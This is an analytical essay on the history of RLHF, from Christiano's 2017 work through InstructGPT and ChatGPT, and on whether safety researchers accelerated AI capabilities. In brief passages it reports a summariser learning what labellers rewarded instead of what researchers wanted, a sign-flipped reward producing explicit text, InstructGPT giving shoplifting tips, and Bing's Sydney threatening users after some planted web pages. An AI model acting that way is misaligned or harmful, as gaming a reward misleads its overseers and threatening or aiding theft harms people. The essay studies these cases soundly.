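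In the best-known result, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips repeatedly, landing upright each time, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Nobody had a reward function for backflips, and it isn't obvious how to write one.

Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues calculated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage, so there was little left to gain from reducing human feedback further. This answered the objection that human feedback was too expensive. They credited earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings, going back to 2011. Their contribution was to make the approach work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks.

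The researchers also learned that they had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected all of them at the start, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a joint DeepMind and OpenAI group that included Leike, Irving and Amodei added demonstrations by expert players to human comparisons. They trained agents on nine games and beat pure imitation of the experts in seven. OpenAI later used the same combination to train language models.

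### The first language models, 2017 to 2019

Christiano had planned to move to language models almost immediately. In mid-2017 Radford helped him build a prototype with an older type of network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a proper version in the first half of 2018 and an early form of amplification by the end of that year. He judged both estimates too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half.

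Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and continued the work. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. The argument has to be in words for a person to judge it, and Christiano recalls that Irving was more convinced than he was that language models were the right place to do this work. In 2018 Irving built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project the following year. Because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time, the team had to create much of its own infrastructure for training large language models. Safety researchers were therefore doing a fair amount of general engineering on language models well before there was a product to sell.

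Ziegler and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They had it continue passages of fiction in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers chose the best of four outputs, since someone who has read the prompt can judge four almost as easily as two.

Style was easy to teach. People preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 86 to 88 per cent of the time, and training on 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement.

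Summarisation worked less well, even with 60,000 comparisons. The models became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news, but skipped greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, by 96 to 4 for Reddit and 84 to 16 for news, but they preferred the output of a program that copied the first three sentences of the source even more.

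One advantage of copying was that the summaries were usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each source and found 26 and 29 accurate, against 8 and 19 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. But they suspected that labellers had checked for copying because that was quick. The model had learned what the labellers rewarded, which differed somewhat from what the researchers wanted. The researchers and the labellers picked the same output less than half the time, when chance alone would give 25 per cent.

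A coding error showed that the method optimises the reward as coded, even when the code is wrong. The error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so training favoured the outputs that people would rate worst while keeping the text fluent. The instructions had told labellers to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

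Ziegler and colleagues openly described their work as important from both "a capability and safety perspective". On safety, they presented it as a step towards amplification and debate. On capability, they singled out dialogue, where the goal is difficult to define without a human participant and a model trained only on examples is more likely to go astray as the conversation lengthens. The commercial use of RLHF may have been bigger than its developers expected, but they had thought of it three years before ChatGPT. They also released code and some of the human comparisons, which gave other laboratories a starting point.

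### Summaries good enough for a product, 2020

Irving left for DeepMind in 2019 and Christiano took over the team, which OpenAI then called the Reflection team. Its next project used only summaries of Reddit posts and aimed to fix problems with the human feedback data. Stiennon and colleagues collected judgements in large batches instead of continuously during training, which made quality easier to control. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

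The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons and used them to train GPT-3-style models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Mann and Brown, both of the GPT-3 team, helped to train and evaluate the underlying models. Before applying RLHF, the researchers used supervised learning to fine-tune each model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. People preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries to the users' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size.

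Some of this advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model still beat the human summaries about 65 per cent of the time. It also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news, so what it had learned apparently applied beyond Reddit posts. When the researchers optimised too hard against the reward model, the summaries got worse.

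The work was expensive for its time. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics chip running for 320 days, and the labellers worked thousands of hours. The team could not also afford to collect an equal quantity of high-quality written examples for the supervised model, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from RLHF itself and how much from the human effort behind it.

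Stiennon and colleagues say that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated the project. They reasoned that a false statement in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but that more powerful systems would make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. This is better evidence for premise 1 than anything in the scaling papers, because it gives a safety reason for the specific experiment. But Christiano says the project refined the 2019 result until it "seemed to be production-ready", though he doesn't say that a product was the aim. Once the method worked this well on one commercially useful task, OpenAI had an obvious reason to try it on others.

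### InstructGPT and the move into production

Some members of Christiano's team began applying the method to OpenAI's products, and Lowe came to lead them. Others stayed closer to the original plan and studied tasks in which people needed help from AI systems, such as summarising whole books. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical work. Leike, who had worked on the 2017 and 2018 papers from DeepMind, succeeded him. His related long-term plan, recursive reward modelling, was for AI systems trained on human feedback to help people evaluate more capable ones.

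After this, safety work and product work are hard to separate. Christiano recalls that Lowe's effort became a separate team, while the resulting paper describes a joint project of the OpenAI Alignment team, led by Lowe and Leike. The project produced InstructGPT, a family of models made from GPT-3. In an interview for Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, traced the project to the excitement about using GPT-3 after its release. But GPT-3 often failed to do what users asked.

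Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and took most of their prompts from customers. These customers had been trying out early versions of InstructGPT, trained only on written examples, on a test page for OpenAI's API. The contractors wrote the first prompts themselves, some of them based on uses that people had described when they applied for access. The training then had three stages:

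| Stage | What the contractors supplied | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Written examples of good answers | About 13,000 |
| Reward model | Rankings of four to nine answers to each prompt | About 33,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing, as the reward model scores the answers | About 31,000 |

Ranking saves labour because one ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model's loss is the one given above, averaged over the pairs. Ouyang and colleagues made one change to the final objective. RLHF had lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard tests, so they added a term that rewards the model for predicting text from its pre-training data. This reversed most of the drop in scores.

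On the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers made, the contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model did what people asked more often, though it did not necessarily know more. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT models invented information in 21 per cent of answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

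The final training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 per cent of the compute OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' uses, investing more in alignment was at that point more cost-effective than training larger models.

For premise 2, this is strong evidence that written examples and RLHF together made GPT-3 much easier to sell, but it doesn't show how much RLHF added. The safety gains in the paper were less even. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but showed no improvement in bias. During training the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues say were their own real priorities. A company training a model for a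 product would probably also have put helpfulness first in training.

The researchers had safety reasons for working with products. Alignment research had been rather abstract, and they could learn from real customers which techniques worked outside the laboratory. They also worried that companies may not use an alignment method with a high "alignment tax", their term for the performance a company must give up to align a model. This worry was sensible, but it meant that the strategy relied on RLHF being attractive to companies. Its commercial appeal was therefore part of the safety case, so the term "capabilities externality", which means a side effect of safety research, doesn't describe it very well.

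### ChatGPT, November 2022

Chat made up only about 8 per cent of the customer requests in InstructGPT's reward-model data. To build a conversational model, OpenAI (2022) started with a newer model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue form. The trainers then ranked alternative replies from their conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI ran several rounds of reinforcement learning against the resulting reward models. OpenAI describes the methods as the same as InstructGPT's, apart from slight differences in data collection.

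OpenAI's announcement does not say who led the project. Its acknowledgements list Schulman first, which fits Christiano's belief that Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and also include Ouyang, Lowe, Leike and Hilton. Schulman had contributed to RLHF from the beginning as lead developer of the reinforcement learning algorithm that Christiano's group used for the robots in 2017. He also led the development of its successor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used in its language-model work from 2019 through to ChatGPT. Both were general-purpose algorithms that the alignment team adopted ready-made.

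When ChatGPT was released, Irving had been gone from OpenAI for about three years and Christiano for almost two. The researchers who had wanted RLHF as a first step towards debate and amplification had developed it, published it and shown that it worked on commercial tasks, but other people made most of the decisions that turned it into a mass-market chatbot. The main exceptions were Leike and Lowe, who led the work on InstructGPT and remained involved.

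### Human feedback in current training

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. In mathematics and programming, a developer can check an answer automatically by comparing it with a known solution or running the code, without a reward model to predict what people would prefer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used both methods to train R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, according to its January 2025 paper. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning with automatic checks. For open-ended requests that no program can mark, it added reward models based on preferences in a later stage. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, also lists RLHF among its training methods, together with feedback from AI models. Companies publish too little to show how much human comparisons contribute to the newest systems, but much of the recent progress in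 mathematics and programming seems to depend on automatic rewards. DeepSeek still drew on the earlier work on RLHF, training R1 with a variant of PPO and a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

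## How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF

By January 2023, two months after its release, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). Microsoft was soon building the technology into Office and Bing. Habryka attributes most of this success to RLHF, while Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have done about as well without it. If Habryka is right, premise 2 holds for RLHF as clearly as it does for scaling.

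RLHF is only one of at least five possible explanations:

- RLHF made the model's answers better or more reliable.
- OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, which was a stronger model than GPT-3 before any fine-tuning.
- Trainers wrote example conversations for it to imitate, so it had learned to hold a dialogue.
- Anyone could use it free of charge by typing into a web page.
- Language models had improved a great deal since 2020 and most people had not noticed.

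OpenAI released all of this to the public at once, so nobody can measure each effect separately. The shares of the credit also need not add up to 100 per cent. One reader of the exchange between Christiano and Habryka gave the example of two people who start a company that neither would have started alone, so each can truthfully say it would not exist without him. Premise 2 depends on how ChatGPT would have fared if OpenAI had used its next-best training method and kept everything else the same.

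### The stronger base model

OpenAI made at least one major update besides RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. It trained the GPT-3.5 models on a mixture of text and computer code that ran to late 2021. Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that the base model was good at both, and that his team soon noticed how useful it was for programming. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka had guessed that there were no major updates apart from RLHF. This was an easy mistake to make because OpenAI gave its models similar names, and its customers did not know that text-davinci-002 was no longer a version of GPT-3 until the company published an index.

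Christiano thinks earlier chatbots failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

However, a better base model cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI sold text-davinci-002 through its API before releasing ChatGPT, and that model found customers but attracted much less attention. Christiano noted in early 2023 that applications built on language models were already making hundreds of millions of dollars. Those businesses grew before OpenAI offered its main RLHF model, text-davinci-003, so language models were commercially viable for some purposes without it. Habryka's claim is more plausible for a chatbot aimed at the general public.

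### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is the closest thing to a direct test of RLHF's contribution. An answer on a Microsoft support forum, *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, places both models in the GPT-3.5 series and describes text-davinci-003 as an improvement on its predecessor. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT.

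OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on answers from other models that labellers had rated seven out of seven. It trained text-davinci-003 with full RLHF, using a reward model and PPO.

Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on several tasks, including sorting 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops into positive, negative and neutral. When the prompt included four worked examples, text-davinci-002 got 91.6 per cent right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2, a gap of 11 reviews that could be chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30 per cent more accurate than text-davinci-002, and did about as well as text-davinci-002 had with examples.

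This suggests that the older model already had the ability but users needed some skill to bring it out. Removing the need for that skill is a modest gain for a programmer who can write a good prompt once and reuse it, but a much larger one for someone who simply types a question, as nearly everyone who tried ChatGPT did.

The newer model was also better at writing rhyming verse, and labellers preferred its explanations of its own answers about 75 per cent of the time. But it was wordy, writing summaries about 65 per cent longer than text-davinci-002's and averaging 42 words when asked for a single sentence, against 23 for the older model. Scale AI had an interest in the result, because it had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003 and ran the tests on a platform it was promoting, but it did report the tests that the newer model lost.

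Christiano had seen similar comparisons and called the difference real but modest. Some users disagreed. One had been unimpressed by text-davinci-002 in several small Turing tests, in which a model tries to pass for a person, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another thought ChatGPT was roughly equal to text-davinci-003 and more annoying. OpenAI also said it generally used the best data available at the time of training, so the two models may have differed in data as well as method.

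Another difficulty is that text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings. OpenAI had models write answers, asked people to rate the answers, and trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the best ones. Some researchers call this a simple form of reinforcement learning because it makes highly rated outputs more likely, especially if the developer repeats the cycle. Others reserve the term for methods that train a model to maximize reward, and consider this imitation of well-chosen examples.

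The answer depends partly on the definition of RLHF, which is disputed. If RLHF means any training on people's ratings of a model's outputs, both models had it, and the comparison measures only what a more elaborate version adds. If it means reinforcement learning against a reward model, text-davinci-002 fairly represents what could be done without it, and that model was quite good. Christiano's defence depends on the narrower definition, which is reasonable because the reward model was the part his team had worked hardest to make practical, whereas picking out the best answers and training the model to copy them is a fairly obvious thing to try.

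### InstructGPT's supervised baseline

Ouyang and colleagues made a more careful comparison for InstructGPT. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on contractors' written answers alone and used this supervised model as the baseline. People preferred the full InstructGPT, which was also trained with RLHF, to the baseline 73.4 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 2 points.

The formula that reward models use for pairwise preferences gives a rough division of the credit. People preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.7, and to the supervised model in 73.4 per cent, which corresponds to about 1.0. By this estimate, RLHF supplied nearly 60 per cent of the total improvement and the written examples supplied the rest. But the formula doesn't fit all the results. It would put GPT-3 with a well-designed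 prompt slightly ahead of the supervised model, whereas Ouyang and colleagues found it behind. It is safer to say that each stage contributed a substantial part of the improvement.

InstructGPT also had more resources than the supervised model. It was trained using the contractors' rankings as well as their written answers, and its training took about twelve times as much compute. As with OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, the comparison therefore doesn't show what the company could have achieved by putting the same effort into more and better written examples. However, Ouyang and colleagues chose the final supervised model by its score from the reward model, so human comparisons also influenced the baseline.

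The choice of training examples mattered about as much as the choice of method. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which consist mostly of academic tasks such as classification and answering set questions. Both models lost to the supervised baseline, by about 70 to 30 and 73 to 27. All three models had learned by imitation, yet the baseline beat the other two by as much as InstructGPT beat the baseline. Christiano supposes that OpenAI could have relied on supervised training if the data were good, and these results suggest that this condition matters a great deal.

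Automatic tests of the three largest models give a less uniform picture than people's overall preferences:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were true | 28% | 52% | 71% |
| Answers that were true and informative | 25% | 27% | 69% |
| Toxicity score with no instruction | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Toxicity score when told to be respectful | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
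| Toxicity score when told to be biased and offensive | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The first two rows come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The supervised model gave many more true answers than GPT-3, but about half of them were uninformative. RLHF greatly increased the share of answers that were both true and informative. The gain was smaller when the prompt instructed the models to decline to comment unless they were certain. In that case, the share rose from 26 to 49 per cent. The gain almost vanished in the smallest models, with 1.3 billion parameters, where the figures were 27 and 29 per cent.

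RLHF did not reduce toxicity any further than the written examples already had, and it made the model considerably more offensive when a user asked it to be.

### Supervised training on good dialogue

Christiano claimed that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues, which none of these experiments tests. Habryka replied that suitable examples would have been much harder to produce. He also thought supervised training would have given OpenAI less control over details of the model's behaviour, including whether it said controversial things. Christiano answered that OpenAI had almost certainly collected supervised data anyway, and that written examples give a developer finer control than ratings do, because they show the model exactly what to write. He agreed that supervised fine-tuning gives worse results, but didn't think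 the difference was large enough to matter.

Schulman is probably the best witness on this point. Patel asked him whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to its customers. Schulman thought someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "decently close", but not with a single round of training on text that people had written. A model has trouble imitating even excellent human text, because the model may not be capable of producing such text itself. The outsider would have needed several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers and the model learned from the corrections. Schulman said this would have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT but taken real work, and that the process looks a bit more like reinforcement learning.

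Schulman has spent his career on reinforcement learning and had no obvious reason to play down its importance, so his answer is good evidence for a qualified version of Christiano's claim. A large batch of well-written dialogues would not have been enough, and the substitute Schulman describes still depends on people reviewing what the model writes. But it did not need a reward model or PPO, and he did not expect the result to be much worse. It is therefore hard to argue that RLHF in the narrow sense was indispensable to ChatGPT, though it may well have made the product better and quicker to build.

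He also thought that just adding a chat interface to the text-davinci-003 generation of models would have brought them decently close to ChatGPT. These models had RLHF but not ChatGPT's dialogue training. By his account, they wrote well and were good at poetry, but were worse at getting facts right and at recognising gaps in their knowledge.

He explained that dialogue helped because labellers already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. OpenAI's earlier models had to complete a piece of text in a helpful way, which confused both the model and the people labelling its answers. With a chatbot, the labellers' judgements made more sense as a whole, and the model developed a more coherent personality. Dialogue therefore improved the human feedback, and some of the apparent effect of RLHF in ChatGPT came from giving the labellers a clearer task.

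By 2022, Google had already trained two chatbots for dialogue, Meena and LaMDA. Schulman considered them very good at conversation but, judging by the examples Google published, thought they were more suited to entertainment, such as pretending to be a character, than to work such as reorganising someone's code.

### The interface and the public's surprise

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, made it easy to try, and released it when people were badly out of date about what language models could do. He expected the public to catch up eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. Another reader argued similarly that a journalist or investor would have been just as excited by a chatbot made with imitation and clever prompts.

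OpenAI's experience before the release fits this explanation. Schulman told Kara Manke, of the University of California, Berkeley, that the company had tried the chatbot on 30 or 40 friends and relatives, who basically liked it but didn't rave about it. Nobody at OpenAI was especially excited either, because GPT-4 had already finished training and was much stronger. Schulman was very surprised by how well ChatGPT caught on, and thought it did so because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality. He also thought people had learned from one another how to use it and what to use it for.

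If RLHF had suddenly turned an unusable product into a usable one, the people who watched it happen would presumably have expected more from the release. But they were not ideal judges. Schulman, for one, had seen the models improve gradually, and small improvements can add up to something that astonishes a newcomer. The friends and relatives are better evidence in this respect, although there were few of them and they knew someone at the company.

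ChatGPT's ease of use also depended partly on its training. A text box is easy to use only if the model gives a sensible answer to whatever people type into it. GPT-3 tended to answer questions with more questions, and putting it behind the same web page would not have changed that. Schulman also told Manke that ChatGPT may have been just above some threshold for accuracy, because it made things up slightly less than its predecessors and was slightly more aware of its own limits. The InstructGPT results suggest that supervised training would have supplied part of the instruction-following ability the interface needed, and that RLHF added to it.

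### Bing's Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft introduced a Bing chatbot, internally named Sydney, that soon began insulting and threatening some of its users. Habryka took this as new evidence in his argument with Christiano. He relied on a guess by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that Microsoft had trained Sydney with simpler methods instead of OpenAI's RLHF process. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed that the next-best technique produces an "economically unviable" product. He added that users of the web forum 4chan had also tried to make ChatGPT misbehave, with much less disastrous results.

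Even if the guess was right, other differences complicate the comparison. Another reader thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, a fault the reader had not seen in text-davinci-002 or LaMDA, neither of which was trained with reinforcement learning. Sydney could also search the web, and some users deliberately planted pages for it to find. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the problem with supervised training alone, Sydney would still fail much worse than ChatGPT.

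Later evidence makes the guess look less secure. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4. Schulman later told Patel that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, from 2022, used everything it had developed for its instruction-following models, then its main reinforcement learning project. He said those versions were sometimes amazing, but they also made things up and occasionally gave "pretty unhinged outputs". He was not talking about Bing, and Microsoft may have trained its chatbot differently. Still, his account shows that an early GPT-4 could behave strangely after reinforcement learning, so Sydney's behaviour is not good evidence that Microsoft had left it out.

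Microsoft still treated Sydney as a product it could sell, keeping the chatbot running and limiting the length of conversations. Christiano had said companies could use this kind of crude fix in place of RLHF.

### Preventing bad answers

One reader of the exchange suggested, while admitting it was a fairly uninformed guess, that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care mainly about the bad answers. Christiano and Habryka could then both be partly right, because RLHF might barely change the average answer but still determine whether the company releases the product.

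One plausible reason to expect such a pattern is that a model that learns only from top-rated answers sees no examples of what to avoid, whereas in reinforcement learning, low scores also make the model's own poor answers less likely. Another commenter pointed out that ordinary benchmarks could easily miss this benefit, because they measure average performance on tame questions, not how a chatbot responds when thousands of people try to provoke it into saying something outrageous.

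The value of avoiding bad answers also depends on how the model is used. One reader said he generated five answers at a time and kept the best, so the worst did not bother him. Someone writing advertisements can work that way, but a public chatbot's owner cannot discard an embarrassing answer before the user sees it.

The InstructGPT paper gives this position mixed support. RLHF greatly reduced false and empty answers, but it did not reduce toxic ones, and it made the model more willing to carry out harmful requests. In one example, when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 replied with a list of similar questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT suggested using quiet corners of the shop, switching bar codes and bribing an employee. The labellers had put helpfulness first during training, so the model had learned to help even with harmful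 requests. RLHF reduces the kinds of bad answer that labellers mark down, so its value to a company worried about bad answers depends on the instructions the company gives its labellers.

There is better evidence that bad answers influence a release. Schulman said that the early GPT-4 models were obviously very good but "not quite ready for prime time", because they were so unreliable. These models had already been through OpenAI's reinforcement learning process. The chat models, by contrast, behaved sensibly and had a better sense of their own limitations, according to Schulman, and OpenAI later combined its chat and instruction data to get the advantages of both. Habryka may therefore be right that OpenAI could not release a chatbot until it had dealt with the bad answers, but the dialogue data seems to have produced a good part of the improvement that he credits to RLHF.

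## Whether other laboratories would soon have done the same

Premise 3 is that the same advances would have come notably later without the safety-motivated researchers. Their usual defence is that somebody else would have done the work at about the same time if they had refused. They may also have been only partly replaceable, since a substitute who arrived a year late would still have left a year's delay. Replaceability also depends on who refuses. If Christiano alone had stayed away from RLHF, Irving or Amodei could have carried on without him. If everyone at OpenAI who worried about catastrophe had stayed away, the substitutes would have had to come from the rest of the company or from a rival.

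The answer may differ for scaling and RLHF. By early 2020 several large companies were building larger and larger language models, but few people outside the AI safety community were training them on human preferences.

### Scaling research at Baidu and MIT

Researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu found much of the scaling laws before OpenAI published them. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasingly large datasets. The experiments took the equivalent of about 50 years on one graphics chip. In all four fields, the error fell as a power law. For models that predict the next word, the exponent was about 0.066, so each doubling of the text cut the loss by a little over 4 per cent. OpenAI later measured a reduction of about 6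 per cent. Two very different network designs gave almost the same exponent, and better designs lowered the error curve without making it steeper.

Hestness and colleagues pointed out that a developer could use such curves to estimate how much computing power a given level of accuracy would require. But they mainly varied the amount of data, used older types of network than the transformer, and offered no rule for dividing a compute budget. Their conclusion about language was also fairly discouraging, because models would need far more data to improve significantly. By their fit, halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much text. They suggested looking for ways to make the curve steeper, whereas OpenAI's researchers found curves almost as shallow and decided to train a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Other laboratories were therefore more likely to make the same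 discovery soon than to spend as much money acting on it.

Amodei worked at Baidu before he joined OpenAI. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu cite his 2016 paper on speech recognition as an early example of power-law gains from more data, and one of them, Gregory Diamos, had worked on it with him. Amodei thus has some claim to the idea from before his time at OpenAI. But Baidu was an ordinary technology company, and its researchers took what they knew to others like it. By the end of 2019, Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou had helped write Google's paper on its T5 model, and Mostofa Patwary had helped build Nvidia's Megatron-LM. T5 and Megatron-LM were two of the largest language models of that year.

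A group based mainly at universities came closer still, four months before OpenAI's paper. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined data and model size in one formula:

error ≈ a × n^−α + b × m^−β + c

Here n is the amount of training data, m is the number of parameters, and c is the error that remains however large both become. The researchers fitted the other constants separately for each dataset, and added an adjustment for models so small that they do no better than guessing. They then predicted the error of large models from small ones with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. For one image dataset and one text dataset, the predictions were off by less than 5 per cent on average. DeepMind used a formula of the same form for one of its three estimates when it corrected Kaplan's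 advice in 2022.

The largest language model that Rosenfeld and colleagues trained had 41 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in OpenAI's study, so they had much less reason to trust the trend at GPT-3's scale. Even so, with two groups this close by 2019, somebody would probably have published something like OpenAI's formulas within a year or two. But a university group could not have acted on them, because it could not have paid for GPT-3.

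### How fast language models were growing

Some companies could have afforded to do the same and were already training larger models every few months. The table leaves out models that use only a small part of their parameters for each word, because they need much less computation to run than their size suggests.

| Announced | Developer | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Google | BERT | 0.34 billion |
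| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion |
| August 2019 | Nvidia | Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | Google | T5 | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Microsoft | Turing-NLG | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| April 2021 | Huawei | PanGu-α | 200 billion |
| August 2021 | AI21 Labs | Jurassic-1 | 178 billion |
| October 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion |
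| December 2021 | DeepMind | Gopher | 280 billion |
| April 2022 | Google | PaLM | 540 billion |

The size of the largest model grew about elevenfold in the year between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG. Another year at that rate would have produced a model of GPT-3's size in early 2021, eight or nine months after GPT-3. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a similar, broader trend, in which the compute used for the largest AI systems was growing about tenfold a year.

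A handful of models is a weak basis for a forecast, and OpenAI had influenced some of them. Nvidia's model, for example, was an enlarged GPT-2. Nvidia and Microsoft built their models partly to demonstrate software for training across many chips, and they would have needed a better reason to pay for a model ten times larger. In the three months after the GPT-3 paper, no other laboratory announced a model of this type even as large as Turing-NLG.

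A determined rival could move quickly. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about seven months after the GPT-3 paper and a year before announcing the model. But DeepMind already knew from GPT-3 that the approach worked, and would presumably have taken longer without that proof. This may not be true of Microsoft. In early 2020 Microsoft had the largest language model of this type, but it let OpenAI use its new supercomputer and licensed GPT-3 that September. If OpenAI had not wanted the supercomputer, Microsoft would have had more reason to enlarge its own model.

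Some people on the AI safety forums replied in 2020 that companies can ignore an obvious technique for years. Their example was AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Sutskever helped build, which won a major contest in 2012. It ran on two graphics cards made for video games, so any large company could have afforded something similar much earlier. The usual answer is that neural networks had few successes before 2012 and many by 2020, so enlarging one no longer took much faith. This answer is convincing for the next few steps in the table, but less so for spending billions of dollars on a single line of research.

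### The substitutes inside OpenAI

The closest substitutes for Amodei's group were its colleagues at OpenAI, especially Radford and Sutskever. According to Hao, OpenAI gave Radford more compute after the first GPT. Radford then collected a larger and more varied dataset while Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of larger models. Without the safety group, OpenAI would have lacked many of the people who worked on GPT-2, but it could have reassigned others, such as its robotics team, which was making slow and expensive progress with a mechanical hand that kept breaking down.

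A delay to GPT-2 could still have had wider effects. Hao reports that many people at OpenAI doubted the value of language models until they saw GPT-2. OpenAI's game-playing system and robot hand had not impressed Bill Gates, because he wanted a system that could read books and answer questions about them. The enlarged GPT-2 was the first thing OpenAI showed him that came close. If OpenAI had lacked such a model in April 2019, Microsoft might have postponed its investment, and with it the supercomputer that OpenAI used for GPT-3. However, Microsoft's chief executive and other senior managers already supported the investment, so Gates's doubts might only have delayed it.

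### Rivals' reactions to GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In *Empire of AI*, Hao argues that another laboratory would not inevitably have done what OpenAI did. She reports that GPT-3 shocked researchers at Google, which had invented the transformer. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google Research, urged his division to pool the compute from its separate language and multimodal projects and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not act on this until ChatGPT threatened their business. Meta's leaders turned down researchers who asked for similar resources. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, thought scaling alone would soon reach its limits. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large models to their existing research but did not drop other projects to make room.

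After ChatGPT's release, Google declared a "code red" and merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to build the Gemini models. Meta also put its full resources into the field, and Chinese companies and investors eagerly began to fund very large models.

A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China, however talented, could have raised a billion dollars for a technology without saying exactly what it would look like and what it would be good for. Hao came to believe that the same was largely true of Silicon Valley, where no company or investor besides OpenAI put "unqualified sums" into scaling before ChatGPT. She attributes OpenAI's spending to its billionaire founders, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money.

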